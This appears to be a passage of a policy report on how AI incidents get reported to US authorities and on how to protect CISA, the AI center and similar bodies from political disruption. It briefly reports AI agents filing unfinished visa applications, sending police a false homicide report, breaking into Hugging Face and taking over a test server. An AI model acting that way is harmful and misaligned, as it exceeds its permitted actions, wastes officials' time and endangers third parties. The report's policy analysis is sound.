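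The Commerce Department was reportedly among the affected organizations. It also houses the AI center, which has the government's main agreements for testing OpenAI's models, but a message to the people who run the department's website doesn't automatically reach the center's staff.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant visas through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026, according to the New York Times, cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). An agent also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide. Anthropic detected the incidents in late September and reported them to the authorities, according to a summary of Axios's reporting by the Polish radio station RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne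 zabójstwo*. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the agents did not breach government systems.

The government's response is better documented in this case than in July. It came from the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, who said the administration had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, fix their systems and prevent a repeat. RMF24 does not say which authorities Anthropic contacted first or on what day.

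These incidents fit poorly into existing categories. An unfinished visa form doesn't involve a break-in, and a false homicide report is a matter for the police. Both waste officials' time, and at a larger scale they could do serious harm, for instance by sending armed officers to the wrong address.

### Why no federal desk appears

The simplest explanation for OpenAI leaving CISA out is that it had no legal duty to report. CISA encourages companies to report but generally can't require it, since the rule on critical infrastructure incidents is still pending. In October, Clayton spoke of considering mandatory reports from AI developers, which suggests that they had no general federal duty to report before then. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI notified Hugging Face, JFrog and dozens of site owners, since some of those notices may have been voluntary too. Those recipients could all use the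 information, for example to replace a password or fix a flaw. OpenAI may have doubted that CISA or the center would do as much with it.

The lack of a government office to take reports explains some cases much better than others. The break-in at Hugging Face was ordinary except for the culprit, and CISA's round-the-clock center takes reports of break-ins. The server takeover inside OpenAI is less clear, because it harmed no outside company. For the visa applications, the State Department was the only natural recipient of a report. CISA's new form has categories for malware, deception, hacking and insiders, according to Help Net Security, but none clearly fits a developer reporting that its own agent has been filling in forms. The voluntary channel to the center and the NSA opened only after Anthropic had found the problem.

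Companies may plausibly have distrusted the center because it was unsettled, but there is little direct evidence that they did. The center had no permanent director for most of this period, and Anthropic had particular reasons for caution after its dispute with the White House and the temporary block on its models in June. However, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story discussed earlier, reports that by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Public support is easy to give and doesn't prove that OpenAI would trust the center with an account of its worst mistakes, but a company that thought the center was a danger to it would have had little reason to ask policymakers to strengthen it.

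Lawyers probably influenced how much the companies said and when. OpenAI hired outside experts to assist its lawyers, a common way to keep parts of an investigation confidential. Hugging Face had already complained to law enforcement, and The Record reported that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. OpenAI had to consider that anything it told one federal agency might reach investigators at another. It still published a 38-page report on August 26, 37 days after it made the connection. Legal caution may explain that delay and the decision to call one affected company only "Organization 1".

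Companies may also have contacted CISA or the center without saying so publicly. CISA promises to protect reporters' information and wouldn't normally announce who had called. The significance of a company's silence depends on how likely it would be to mention such a call. If we start with a 50 percent chance that OpenAI told CISA, and a company that had done so would leave it out of its public account 60 percent of the time, the omission lowers the chance to about 38 percent. If the company would leave it out only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 17 percent. OpenAI's report mentions a conference presentation and two outside research groups, which makes the lower figure somewhat more believable. But a company facing a possible criminal investigation might have reasons to name researchers and leave out officials.

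The earliest events probably weren't reported promptly because the developers didn't know they had anything to report, which has little to do with the government. OpenAI's staff saw pieces of the evidence without understanding what they meant, and Anthropic found its agents' visa applications weeks or months after the agents had submitted them. OpenAI is now writing rules for which kinds of model behavior its staff must escalate and who decides whether to stop a test. Those rules could improve early reporting as much as a new federal phone number would.

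The lack of a duty to report seems the strongest explanation for the silence about the break-in itself, though private contacts are a real possibility. The evidence doesn't show that staff cuts at CISA or the changes at the AI center caused either company to keep quiet.

### State and European recipients

Developers have other places to report, and some of these come with legal deadlines.

| Recipient | Deadline | Duty applies from |
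|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |

California's law gives developers a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell a suitable public authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, the legal deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets a limit of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

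These laws may not cover the 2026 incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. The European duty applies to models on the EU market, but an internal research model carried out most of that break-in. A developer might therefore have to report one incident to California or EU authorities but not have to report another to anyone.

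State and European offices can keep receiving incident reports when priorities change in Washington, but they can't easily take over CISA's job of warning American infrastructure operators. A developer with several deadlines to meet during an emergency may also put off reports that no law requires, such as the voluntary one to the AI center.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Force's recommendations are due by February 1, 2027. Clayton told an interviewer on October 17 that one of the Force's main priorities was deciding how AI companies report incidents and how industry and government then respond. He wanted a timely and complete process, and said developers are responsible when their products hack a website.

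After the Anthropic incidents, the Force said publicly that notifying victims and repairing harm was a national security obligation, and that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24 points out that the statement specified no penalties. A White House statement can't create a legal duty by itself, and the September accord that Clayton cites as the basis for his approach is voluntary. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it would not cover developers that don't sell to the military on that scale.

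Mandatory reporting would solve one of the problems described above, since a company could no longer choose to tell only its victims. It would also need to define clearly when the reporting period begins. Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications as early as May, and Anthropic found out in September. If officials count that as a four-month delay, developers will have less reason to search their old records for incidents nobody has noticed. Starting the period at discovery avoids this, but it then requires some check on companies that avoid looking for incidents.

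Clayton described the government's role as "the cop on the beat". That may reassure the public, but a company in the middle of an incident wants help as well as supervision, and it may tell a police officer less than it would tell a technician. The Force could recommend separate offices for helping companies and supervising them, or rules limiting what investigators may do with a report.

It also has to decide who will receive the reports after February. Clayton heads the Force while serving as director of national intelligence, and the president can replace him in both jobs. He could hand the work to CISA, which already takes reports at all hours, or to the AI center, which knows more about the models but is far smaller. Either would need staff on duty who can recognize that the takeover of one company's test server warrants a call before the tests resume.

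## Comparable bodies and the safeguards they had

This section compares bodies that faced similar pressure with different protections, because CISA and the AI center alone would make legal protection look almost useless. CISA lost about a third of its staff despite having a statute, while the AI center kept testing models through a change of president without one.

Britain's AI Security Institute also began without a statute. The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), from which CISA's incident service grew, went through repeated reorganizations inside DHS. One president tried several times to close the US Chemical Safety Board, although it had a statute, fixed terms for its members and a position outside the executive departments.

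| Body | Legal basis | Fixed terms for leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI center | Secretary's decision | No | Two new names, a new task list, a flat budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | No | One new name, a much larger budget than the US center's |
| US-CERT | Department's decision; its parent center gained a statute in 2014 | No | Several reorganizations, service continued |
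| CISA | Statute | No | Lost about a third of its staff, then began rehiring |
| Chemical Safety Board | Statute | Five years | Congress kept funding it despite proposals to close it |

### Britain: the same start, a bigger budget

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of the American one. Neither institute was created by statute. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and in February 2025 its ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. Lutnick made a similar change to the American institute four months later.

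The two offices then diverged in funding and publishing. The American center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget of roughly $80 million, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The British institute kept publishing under its new name and released a *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The American center appears to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models in mid-2026.

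The lack of a statute therefore can't by itself explain the American center's troubles. One likely reason for the difference is that Labour broadly agreed with the Conservatives about what the institute was for, so the change of government put little pressure on it. Britain's system also helps, because a British government normally has the votes to pass its own budget and there is no equivalent of a US shutdown.

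None of this binds future ministers, who could shrink the British institute as easily as Labour renamed it. The institute also doesn't respond to emergencies, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre handles serious cyber incidents. The comparison is therefore about how stable a testing office is, not how well a service responds to incidents.

### US-CERT: four presidents and several reorganizations

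DHS set up US-CERT in 2003 to warn about cyber threats and take incident reports. In 2009 the department placed it inside a new operations center, which Congress wrote into law in 2014. Congress turned the parent directorate into CISA in 2018, and CISA retired the US-CERT name in 2023. The name had been in use under four presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden.

US-CERT's reporting channel stayed open through a change of president and the 2009 reorganization. The Government Accountability Office counted 5,503 incidents that federal agencies reported to US-CERT in fiscal 2006 and 67,168 in fiscal 2014, about twelve times as many. The increase makes it unlikely that the service broke down in 2009. It doesn't prove that US-CERT gave good help, since agencies had to report and were getting better at spotting intruders.

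These reorganizations mostly moved a growing function from one part of the department to another. In 2025, by contrast, CISA kept its name and its place in DHS but lost staff. Someone reporting an incident is much worse off when an office loses staff than when it changes its name, although a new name also causes problems because old email addresses and web links stay in emergency plans for years.

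### The Chemical Safety Board: what a failed closure cost

The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at refineries and chemical plants. Congress created it in 1990, and it opened in 1998. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints with Senate approval. It can recommend changes but can't fine anyone.

Trump proposed closing the board in his first budget, in 2017, and again in later budgets. Congress kept funding it at $11 million to $12 million a year. His second administration also proposed closing it in 2025, but the earlier proposals are more useful here because their effects had time to show.

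The board survived, but the threat damaged it. In 2018 the inspector general who audits it warned that uncertainty about its future made it harder to attract and keep staff. Members' terms ran out, and from May 2020 until early 2022 the board had a single member. Unfinished investigations piled up, and the board didn't finish the old ones until the end of 2023.

The threat of closure was only one cause. Even when an administration wants to keep a board, it can be slow to nominate members, and the Senate can be slow to confirm them. But an investigator deciding whether to take a job at the board in 2018 had good reason to worry about its next budget, even if Congress was likely to save it.

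The same loss of staff would do more harm to a response service than it did to the board, because a utility with ransomware on its pumps needs help immediately. An accident investigation can be delayed a year, although the delay puts other plants with the same faulty valve at some risk.

### Founding by statute

A statute mainly protects a body from sudden closure. Because a statute created the Chemical Safety Board, Trump could only ask Congress to end it. An executive order had created the Cyber Safety Review Board, and DHS removed all its members on inauguration day. A statute does much less to protect staffing, as CISA's case shows.

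Statutory authority also protects a body only while it remains in force. After the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office's authority expired, the office depended on funding laws to keep operating, and Congress agreed to dismantle it in the 2026 appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026).

The U.S. House bill that would put the AI center into law would also expire, five years after enactment. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with cosponsors including Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The provisions below are from the bill as introduced.

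The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST. The center would measure AI risks, test advanced models under voluntary agreements, help write standards and help companies and federal agencies share information about risks. That last task could cover incident reports, but the bill does not require the center to accept them, assign staff to handle them or help victims.

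The bill would have prevented some of the events of 2025 and 2026 but not others.

| What officials did | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Renamed the center | Yes, for its legal name |
| Rewrote its tasks | Partly: core duties would be fixed, but the director could add others |
| Removed a director within days | No |
| Stopped publishing model assessments | No: the director would decide whether to publish |
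| Gave sensitive cyber testing to the NSA | No, though the center could also run classified tests |
| Asked staff to report informally to the White House | No, though the director would gain a formal route to the National Security Council |

Its confidentiality rules are stronger. Information a developer gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. A company worried about regulators using its test results would have much less reason to withhold them.

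The protection has two gaps, however. First, it covers only developers of advanced models and organizations able to develop or evaluate them, so a hospital or water utility that reported harm from someone else's AI agent would generally not be protected. Second, confidentiality would expire with the rest of the section. A developer that shared an account of its worst failure in the fourth year would be protected by this law for about a year, and would then depend on other laws or on Congress renewing it. A sentence keeping the protection in force for information already received would fix the second gap.

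The bill restricts regulatory use of the material, but it does not bar prosecutors or intelligence agencies from seeing it. A company in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face break-in, with a complaint already before law enforcement, would probably still consult its lawyers before reporting.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, enough for 125 people at the $160,000 each assumed earlier, with nothing left for computing. It would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. This could help the center compete with AI companies for staff, but 15 people could keep only about three seats filled around the clock.

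The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, then withdrew both, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported more money but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* suggests that the right figure might be even higher than $100 million.

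An earlier draft, the "Great American AI Act", went further. Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released it in June, and it would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. It would also have required the center to create ways to report serious AI safety incidents, though the center's authorities would have ended after three years, as ArcaMax reported. The two lawmakers then split the draft among several committees. Mandatory incident reporting went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, while the provisions on the center's legal status stayed in H.R. 9363. Congress could now pass one bill without the other. Incident reporting could become mandatory while the center that receives the reports still lacks a secure legal basis, or the center could gain that basis without any mandatory reports to receive.

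*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December, but by the start of that month the partnership behind them was under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte.

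Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for AI safety laws but calls the timing uncertain under a divided government. The center has a better chance than most proposals because members of both parties support it, as does Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. But Kratsios told the House Science Committee that he wants the center to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk. If it did only that, it could be no help in an emergency even with a secure legal basis.

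### A staffing clause without a number

If a statute doesn't protect staff, Congress can try to protect them directly. Federal News Network reported that negotiators agreed in January 2026 that CISA must keep "sufficient staff to effectively carry out its statutory missions".

That sentence is not in the part of the law that covers CISA. The text that the Senate passed, and that the House accepted according to the Congressional Record, funds CISA and adds one special provision, about buying information on cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's review of changes in the act's provisions since 2025 lists nothing new on CISA's staffing. The negotiators most likely put the sentence in the explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, along with the $20 million for critical positions.

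Agencies usually follow such statements because the committees that write them also write the next budget, but courts generally don't enforce them. The table in this statement does have legal force, because the act requires CISA to spend its operating money in the amounts listed there. That makes it harder to move money out of threat hunting, but it doesn't set how many threat hunters CISA must employ.

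It is also hard to say whether CISA has complied with the clause, because it sets no staffing number. The 40 percent vacancy rate in key mission areas that Montgomery cited the day before the act became law suggests too few staff. But CISA could answer that most of its losses came before the act, that it began hiring soon after, and that it was still performing every duty in its statute.

Other parts of the same act are much stricter. One section forbids using any of the act's money to cut staff, including contractors, at a Coast Guard computer center. Congress has included that ban since fiscal 2008. The administration asked to drop it for 2026, and the House committee's version did, but the final law kept it. Another section takes $100,000 from the operating budget of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for each day it is late in opening applications for certain grants.

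Congress could combine the two methods for incident response. It could require CISA to keep four trained people on duty at all hours and to report every month whether it had done so. For each day CISA fell short, Congress could take a fixed sum from the secretary's office. Taking the money from CISA itself would be a mistake, because it would leave an understaffed agency with even less money to pay staff.

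A minimum staffing number would block deliberate cuts below it and give outsiders a figure to check. It would not stop people from resigning or ensure that their replacements were skilled. A manager could meet it by hiring four people who had never worked with a pump controller. The budget office could also treat the minimum as enough and decline to fund more staff.

According to the Senate Appropriations Committee text, the 2026 act measures later changes against DHS's first monthly staffing report of the fiscal year. Any baseline from that year would already exclude the people who left CISA in 2025, so the rule could slow further cuts but would not reverse the earlier ones.

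Senate appropriators have since moved toward targets that are easy to check. Their fiscal 2027 proposal recommends about $2.68 billion for CISA, including more than $60 million to fill critical positions, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would also have CISA keep at least ten regional offices and a dedicated cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. These directions are again in an explanatory statement, and the proposal had not become law by early December.

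Congress can fund an office that officials have already closed. The January bill included money for two DHS oversight offices that the administration had shut the previous year, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*. Funding makes it possible to reopen an office, but reopening also requires rehiring staff, who may have found other jobs.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

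CISA received about $2.605 billion for fiscal 2026, which confirms the January figure. Of that, $2.219 billion (85 percent) was for operations, the account that pays for staff. Nearly all of the operations money was available for only one year. The other $386 million was for equipment and construction, and Congress gave CISA three years to spend it, up from two. CISA could therefore have money for new sensors when it can't pay the analysts who read them.

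Multi-year salary funding would let a team keep working with pay when Congress misses a deadline. It would have helped CISA considerably in 2026. In late March the Senate passed a bill that included CISA's funding, but the House did not approve it until April 30, according to Mountain Media News' *Three shutdowns later, Trump signs bill that finishes funding the government*. The dispute over immigration enforcement held up CISA's budget for those last five weeks.

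Congress has shown it can avoid this. In June it passed a $70 billion law that funds immigration enforcement through the end of Trump's term (CBS News, *Trump signs $70 billion immigration bill, capping lengthy fight over ICE funding*, 2026). Protecting a reporting desk would cost far less. The four-seat desk described earlier needs 21 people, who would cost about $3.4 million a year, or roughly $10 million for three years. A full response service, with travel, laboratories and specialists, would cost more but still take up a small part of CISA's budget.

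The main remaining danger is that officials don't spend the money. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that much of it would expire before Congress had to act. The next month the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion. In a provisional order, the Court said the law on withheld funds probably barred the aid groups from suing as they had. A utility that lost CISA's help because officials withheld money could face the same obstacle.

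One-year funding is the most exposed to this tactic because it expires every September. Three-year funding gives Congress and the courts longer to respond, but it has the same problem in its final months.

Longer funding also weakens Congress's control, because appropriators who fund a service three years ahead have less influence if it performs badly in the first year. They could limit this loss by giving multi-year money only to the desk and its responders and funding the rest of CISA annually.

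### Fixed terms for leaders

Neither CISA's director nor the AI center's has a fixed term, and Obernolte's bill would not give the center's director one. A fixed term can discourage a new president from routinely replacing an agency's head, but it does not by itself prevent dismissal. Trump dismissed FBI Director James Comey less than four years into his ten-year term.

Stronger laws let the president remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Recent court orders have made that protection much less dependable. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two labor boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, and in July it did the same for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It heard a broader challenge to such protections, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that December.

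The interim orders matter to an incident service however the law develops, because removed officials can be out of office for many months while their cases continue. Even if a director is later reinstated, the service will have gone without them during that time.

Fixed terms don't prevent vacancies. The Chemical Safety Board's members had five-year terms, yet the board had only one member for more than a year and a half. CISA's problem since January 2025 has likewise been the lack of a confirmed director, not the early removal of one. A rule naming a senior career official to take over automatically, with full powers, would do more for continuity than a fixed term, but it would also reduce the pressure on presidents and senators to fill the job.

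House Republicans are considering a replacement for the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members DHS dismissed in 2025. A bill from Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, without power to regulate, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Nobody could face civil or criminal liability on the basis of the board's findings, which should make companies more willing to talk to it. A statute would protect the board from similar dismissals only if it also limited the secretary's power to remove members. Because the board would be part of CISA, it could also lose investigators whenever CISA lost staff.

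### Excepted status in a shutdown

In 2026, excepted status kept CISA's operations center open and its responders working on imminent threats, but it did not pay for travel or stop experienced responders from resigning.

The status also depends on officials' judgment about which work protects life or property, and preventive work such as security tests usually loses out.

That judgment could be even harder for AI incidents. A developer may report that a model took control of a test server, with no outside victim and no obvious danger to anyone. An official deciding whom to keep at work could reasonably send home the only person who understood the report. Congress could decide this in advance by listing the handling of AI incident reports among the excepted functions. That would protect the work during a funding lapse but would not prevent cuts made while the government is open.

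### Service by an outside contractor

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has worked on computer security incidents since 1988, through seven changes of president. The Defense Department's research agency set it up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. The center later helped DHS create US-CERT. Its staff work for the university, so a federal hiring freeze or buyout doesn't apply to them directly.

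A contractor can also keep working through a shutdown if the government has already committed the money, and it can hire specialists at salaries a federal agency can't match. The main danger is losing funding, as MS-ISAC did and CVE nearly did. Ending a contract, as CISA did with its red-team contractors, may also be easier than dismissing employees.

A contractor can't simply take over government powers such as the CISA director's authority to issue subpoenas. Companies would also want to know whether the legal protections for information they give the government still apply when a contractor holds it. A government officer would have to stay involved for at least these two reasons, so the arrangement would still depend partly on the agency.

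Contract terms can reduce the danger. A five-year contract paid a year in advance, with twelve months' notice of termination, would give users time to find an alternative. The contract should also specify who keeps the incident files when it ends. Otherwise a company's report could pass to a rival contractor that the company never chose to trust.

### A second recipient with copies of the data

These safeguards are all meant to keep one service running. Another approach is to name a second body to take over if that service fails, and to give it copies of the reports it would need. None of the five bodies in the table appears to have had such an arrangement for incident reports.

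A second recipient helps less if it faces the same risks as the first. Suppose again that each host has a 15 percent chance of a damaging disruption every year.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one host goes four years without disruption |
|---|---|
| One host | 0.52 |
| Two hosts with unrelated risks | 0.77 |
| Two hosts that share about half their risk | 0.67 |
| Two hosts that share all their risk | 0.52 |

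The FBI would be a natural second recipient for reports of break-ins, since it already takes them and has agents across the country. But it answers to the same president as CISA. It is also a law enforcement agency, so a company worried about prosecution might not want its report copied there automatically.

A state office or a nonprofit shares less of the political risk. California's Office of Emergency Services and the Center for Internet Security are possible candidates, but neither has CISA's subpoena power, and each would need new legal protection for the files. According to Lau and colleagues, House members also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, intended as a rapid-response body after AI failures. The caucus could quickly bring an incident to Congress's attention, but its legislators could not do technical work such as repairing a server.

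Every extra copy of a report is another place it can leak from. Encrypting the second recipient's copy can limit this risk, if the recipient can open it only after a set event, such as the first host failing to acknowledge a report within 24 hours. The trigger has to be automatic, because a secretary of homeland security who had to certify that CISA had failed would have strong reason to delay.

The two hosts would also have to run joint exercises at least once a year, because a state office serving as the fallback would probably struggle when it first had to take over if it had never handled a federal report. CISA cancelled or delayed exercises during the 2026 lapse, when a second recipient would have needed to be ready.

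### What the protection costs

Safeguards against political interference can also keep bad managers in office. In June 2014 a House committee published a report criticizing management at the Chemical Safety Board, including its treatment of whistleblowers. The chair stayed until March 2015, about three months before his term was due to end. A nine-month delay like this may be tolerable at an accident board, but a response service with a failing director on a fixed term might mishandle hundreds of incidents in that time.

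Accountability also weakens less visibly when Congress funds a desk for three years, guarantees its staffing and shields its director, because the people who depend on the desk have fewer ways to make it improve. They can complain to a member of Congress, but Congress has already given up some of its usual means of pressure. This is a reason to require the desk to publish regularly how many reports it received and how quickly it answered.

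The third drawback of independence is distance from people who can act. CISA's recovery supports the earlier argument about the AI center, that closeness to the president can help a body, because political leaders waived the usual limits on CISA's hiring. An independent commission with the same shortage might have spent a year asking for a waiver. A warning that an AI agent is breaking into hospitals also has to reach people who can mobilize the NSA or call a company's chief executive that night.

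Obernolte's bill is meant to give the center some of this access without moving it out of NIST. The White House would have to include the center's director in any process on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. This wouldn't guarantee the center any influence, but it would make it harder to leave the center out, as the June 2026 order on cyber testing did.

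Some politicians want a more complete separation. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat just elected to the Senate from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches, according to Crowell & Moring. A bill planned by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would instead let the homeland security secretary, who answers to the president, order AI systems shut down after certain catastrophic incidents.

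The case for protection from dismissal is much weaker for an official who can shut down a company's systems than for a technician who takes incident reports. A shutdown could cost the company billions of dollars and cut off its customers, so voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the decision. Taking a report, helping the victim and keeping the file private require far less discretion over other people's property. Congress could protect the people who do that work and leave shutdown orders to an official whom the president can dismiss.
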